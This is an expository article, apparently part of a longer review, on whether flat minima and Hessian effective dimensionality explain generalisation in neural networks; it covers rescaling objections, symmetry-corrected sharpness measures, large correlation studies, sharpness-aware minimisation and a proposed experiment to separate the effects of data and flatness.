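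| Measure | Varying width | Varying width and depth | Varying width, 20% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective dimensionality | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Logarithm of path-norm | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Path-norm | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Magnitude-aware PAC-Bayes sharpness | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| PAC-Bayes sharpness | −0.84 | −0.86 | 0.66 |

Effective dimensionality beats both sharpness measures, but the logarithm of the path-norm, which uses no curvature, does at least as well. If we also count test error and the gap between training and test performance, the log path-norm comes out ahead in six of the nine comparisons. Maddox and colleagues tried the logarithm only after the plain path-norm had done badly, and they warn that it is sensitive to the details of the experiment.

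These correlations are weaker evidence than they look because each experiment varied only network size. Any quantity that falls steadily with width would correlate positively with a test loss that does the same. PAC-Bayes sharpness grows with width, which explains its negative correlations.

Maddox and colleagues also used only about 100 eigenvalues for the large networks, so their estimate of effective dimensionality cannot exceed about 100. They expected the remaining eigenvalues to add little, but the long tails measured since then make that doubtful. They did compute every eigenvalue for small networks on a toy two-spirals problem, where the effective dimensionality again followed the test loss through double descent, this time as depth increased.

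### Perturbing the sloppy directions

Maddox and colleagues then tested how moving the weights along sloppy directions affects a network's predictions. They trained a classifier with 2,181 weights on points from two interleaved spirals. A random step half as long as the weight vector, taken along the 500 eigenvectors with the least curvature, changed no predicted labels. A step a hundredth as long along the three stiffest eigenvectors moved the decision boundary substantially.

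Moving the weights of a CIFAR-10 network with about 62,000 parameters in directions perpendicular to the top 200 eigenvectors left the predicted labels of more than 99% of both training and test images unchanged.

The results on test images are more informative, because they show that steps in directions that hardly changed predictions on the training images also hardly changed them on similar new images. But the experiment doesn't show how the same steps affect unfamiliar inputs, where a Bayesian posterior's predictions would need to vary. The steps were also far shorter than those in typical Laplace sampling.

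### Rescaling the weights

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) contains the best-known objection to all three claims. Multiplying a ReLU unit's input by a positive number c multiplies its output by c. If we ignore biases, we can therefore multiply all the weights entering a hidden layer by c and divide all those leaving it by c without changing the function. The Hessian H becomes DHD, where D is a diagonal matrix with 1/c for each weight entering the layer and c for each weight leaving it.

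The same change is possible in the two-weight network. Moving the weights from (1, 1) to (c, 1/c) changes the non-zero eigenvalue to 100(c² + 1/c²) and rotates the stiff direction to (1/c, c).

| c | Non-zero eigenvalue | Stiff direction | Effective dimensionality, α = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | (0.71, 0.71) | 0.17 |
| 2 | 425 | (0.24, 0.97) | 0.30 |
| 10 | 10,000 | (0.01, 1.00) | 0.91 |

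In a larger network, rescaling can change which directions count as stiff. With c = 10, curvature within the first layer falls by a factor of 100 and curvature within the second rises by the same factor. If we ignore the links between layers, a first-layer direction with λ = 1,000 falls to 10, while a second-layer direction with λ = 10 rises to 1,000. If α is 100, the first direction has changed from stiff to sloppy and the second has done the reverse.

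Dinh and colleagues also prove that rescaling can make many Hessian eigenvalues large at once. If the Hessian has rank r and the smallest layer has n weights, rescaling can make at least r − n eigenvalues exceed any chosen value. In an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 600 units, the smallest layer is the last, with 6,000 weights. If the Hessian has rank 500,000, rescaling can therefore produce an equivalent network with at least 494,000 stiff directions.

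Measuring the volume of the low-loss region doesn't help, because that volume can be infinite. In the two-weight network, the weights whose product is within ε of 1 form a strip that narrows as it runs along the axes but still has infinite area. Dinh and colleagues prove that, in a network with one hidden layer, the low-loss region around every minimum has infinite volume, provided that neither layer's weights are all zero.

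However, *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?* (2025) notes that rescaling cannot make a sharp solution arbitrarily flat, because curvature is lowest when the two layers balance, as at c = 1 in the table. The rescaling argument therefore proves that sharp networks can generalise well, but not that flat ones can generalise badly.

The same paper proves the second point separately for classifiers. As a network becomes more confident in the training labels, Λ_n shrinks and the loss flattens, however badly the network generalises. In the paper's experiments, gradient descent with a constant step size did not reach these flat solutions that generalise badly, especially with many examples.

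### Three replies

One reply is to measure sharpness differently. *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) multiplies curvature by the squared norm of the weights. Adaptive sharpness, which Kwon and colleagues introduced in 2021, scales each weight's perturbation in proportion to that weight's size. For small perturbations, this multiplies each Hessian entry H_ij by |w_i w_j|. All four entries of the two-weight network's scaled Hessian then equal 100 at every c, so its top eigenvalue is always 200.

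Transformers have more symmetries than this corrects for. Their attention layers depend on the product W_Q W_Kᵀ, which has the same kind of symmetry as the product BA in LoRA. *Hide & Seek* (da Silva, Dangel and Oore, 2025) treats all such equivalent weights as a single point and measures sharpness along geodesics in the resulting space. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) also removes symmetries, and attributes some of the apparent flatness to how the weights represent the function rather than to the function itself.

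A second reply is to keep a fixed prior, which distinguishes between equivalent weights. With α = 1, the two-weight network at (1, 1) has a penalty of ½‖w‖² + ½ ln(1 + λ) = 3.65. At (10, 0.1) the penalty is 54.6, so the sharper copy is also far less probable. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (Lintilhac and Shaikh, 2026) makes a similar point about PAC-Bayes bounds, where sharpness has to be balanced against the size of the weights. But the penalty still depends on which copy training finds. Choosing the best rescaling, as Rouchouse and colleagues do, removes this dependence.

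A third reply is to measure steps by how much they change the predictions, using the Fisher matrix F. This distance doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates. But where the Hessian equals F, a step of unit length raises the loss by the same amount in every direction outside the null space, so curvature measured this way no longer distinguishes stiff directions from sloppy ones.

In 2019, Liang and colleagues instead used F to measure the size of the weights, as wᵀFw. In the two-weight network, this is 400 at every c. However, because the output is a product of two weights, wᵀFw is proportional to the square of the output, so it does not measure the number of stiff directions either.

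### Sharpness and test error in large studies

Early studies mostly supported the idea that flatter networks generalise better. Keskar and colleagues linked the poor performance of networks trained with large batches to sharper minima. Jiang and colleagues later found a strong correlation between flatness and generalisation across many small image classifiers, though Dziugaite and colleagues objected that the way Jiang's group averaged its results could hide failures.

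Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, repeated the comparison with adaptive sharpness and larger networks. They measured the rank correlation between sharpness and test error, which is 1 if the two always rank a pair of networks in the same order and −1 if they never do. A positive value means flatter networks tend to have lower test error.

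| Networks | Result |
|---|---|
| 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet | Correlation near zero or negative |
| 72 CLIP image models, nearly all fine-tuned on ImageNet | No useful prediction of ImageNet error; flatter models worse on shifted images |
| 50 BERT language models fine-tuned on the MNLI inference task | Correlation never above 0.04 |
| ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 | 0.30 or −0.36, depending on whether they normalised the outputs |
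| Vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 | As low as −0.68 |

Sharpness predicted test error among ResNets trained with the same data augmentation. Andriushchenko and colleagues think sharpness mainly reflects the learning rate. Higher learning rates produce flatter networks and often help when training from scratch, but in fine-tuning they can destroy useful features already learned. The correlation between flatness and generalisation can therefore change sign even if neither affects the other.

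The right measure of sharpness also depends on the data. In a simple network with outputs Σ u_i v_i x_i, one kind of average adaptive sharpness equals the sum of |u_i v_i|, while the worst-case version equals the largest |u_i v_i|. The sum is a good guide to generalisation when only a few inputs matter, and the maximum is better suited to tasks where many do.

Correcting for all the symmetries of attention strengthened the correlations but did not give them a consistent sign. In experiments by da Silva and colleagues, the correction raised the size of the correlation from 0.41 to 0.71 for ImageNet transformers, where it was negative, and from 0.06 to 0.38 for models fine-tuned on MNLI, where it was positive. They say the measure is of limited use for prediction until someone can explain the difference in sign.

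Tang and colleagues found that conventional sharpness measures were almost useless for predicting how well language models generalise, but that the power-law structure of the Hessian did predict it during training. This result favours measures that use more of the Hessian's spectrum than its top eigenvalue, although it doesn't show that the properties they measure cause good generalisation.

### Training for flatness

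Changing flatness deliberately gives better evidence of causation than comparing finished networks. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which Foret and colleagues introduced in 2021, does this at each training step:

1. Compute the gradient and move a short distance uphill along it.
2. Compute the gradient at this worse point.
3. Return to the original weights and update them with the second gradient.

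SAM needs two gradients per step instead of one. It often improves test accuracy, particularly for vision transformers, and Bahri, Mobahi and Tay reported gains for language models in 2022.

That success does not show that flatness is responsible. *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (Wen, Li and Ma, 2023) identifies three situations in two-layer ReLU networks. In the first, flatness provably implies generalisation. In the second, some of the flattest networks generalise badly, and sharpness-minimising training finds networks that generalise badly too. In the third, some of the flattest networks generalise badly, but the training still finds networks that generalise well, so something other than low sharpness must explain its success there.

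Other recent theoretical work supports the same conclusion. *Flat Minima and Generalization* (2025) proves that flat minima can generalise poorly even in convex problems, which have no separate valleys. *Flatness and Generalization* (2026) shows that a generalisation guarantee covering every minimum of a given flatness becomes vacuous if the flatness requirement is too loose.

The best causal evidence that flatness improves generalisation comes from *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* (2025), which uses a measure called relative flatness. Penalising flatness during training consistently delayed generalisation, even on real datasets, while encouraging flatness brought no substantial improvement. The paper concludes that flatness may be necessary and that ordinary training already provides enough of it. But the penalty could also disrupt training in other ways, so the delay alone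 doesn't show that flatness is necessary.

### Whether the data produce both

Flatness cannot fully explain good generalisation. In linear regression, the Hessian depends only on the inputs and the noise, so every solution is equally flat, including those that generalise badly. For example, in the earlier linear model w1·x1 + w2·x2, x2 was zero throughout training, so w2 can take any value without changing the training loss or the Hessian.

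If new inputs resemble the training inputs, x2 will usually stay close to zero and an error in w2 will have little effect on the predictions. The data then produce both the sloppy direction and the good predictions. This fits Maddox and colleagues' finding that steps along sloppy directions left test labels almost unchanged, and the link Mao and colleagues describe between input correlations and the Hessian.

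The labels matter too. Lintilhac and Shaikh studied transformers that learn functions of bit strings, built from ω parity terms that each depend on D bits. They constructed a transformer for each function and proved that the trace of its Hessian is at most of order ωD³, so simple functions, with small ω and D, have flat solutions. Their generalisation bound assumes that training finds weights no larger and no sharper than the constructed ones. In their experiments, the size and sharpness of the trained weights were both about a hundred times smaller than in the constructed ones.

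For ten terms of two bits each and strings of 20 bits, the bound became non-vacuous at 8,192 examples with a partly measured sharpness term. The fully analytical version would need about two billion examples. In this theory, flatness is a step in explaining generalisation, but the flat solutions are available because the task is simple.

An experiment could separate the effect of the data from that of flatness by varying each on its own:

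1. Draw one set of inputs with a known, rapidly decaying spectrum.
2. Label them in two ways, once with a function of the input directions that vary most and once with a function of those that vary least.
3. For each labelling, train some networks normally, some with a penalty that lowers effective dimensionality and some with one that raises it. Use a symmetry-corrected version of the measure.
4. Keep the architecture, learning rate and batch size fixed, and stop every network at the same training loss, with its outputs normalised.
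5. Repeat with many random starting points and compare test errors.

If flatness causes good generalisation, lowering the effective dimensionality should reduce test error under both labellings. If the task instead causes both flatness and good generalisation, effective dimensionality should predict the difference in test error between the two labellings, but changing the effective dimensionality under either labelling should have little effect on test error.

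A second penalty that lowers effective dimensionality in a different way would help to detect side effects. If flatness matters, equal reductions in effective dimensionality should improve generalisation equally under both penalties. A fully corrected measure of flatness is the same for all weights that compute the same function, so no version of the experiment can change flatness while keeping the function fixed. The experiment can only show whether training that favours flatter functions also finds functions that generalise better.
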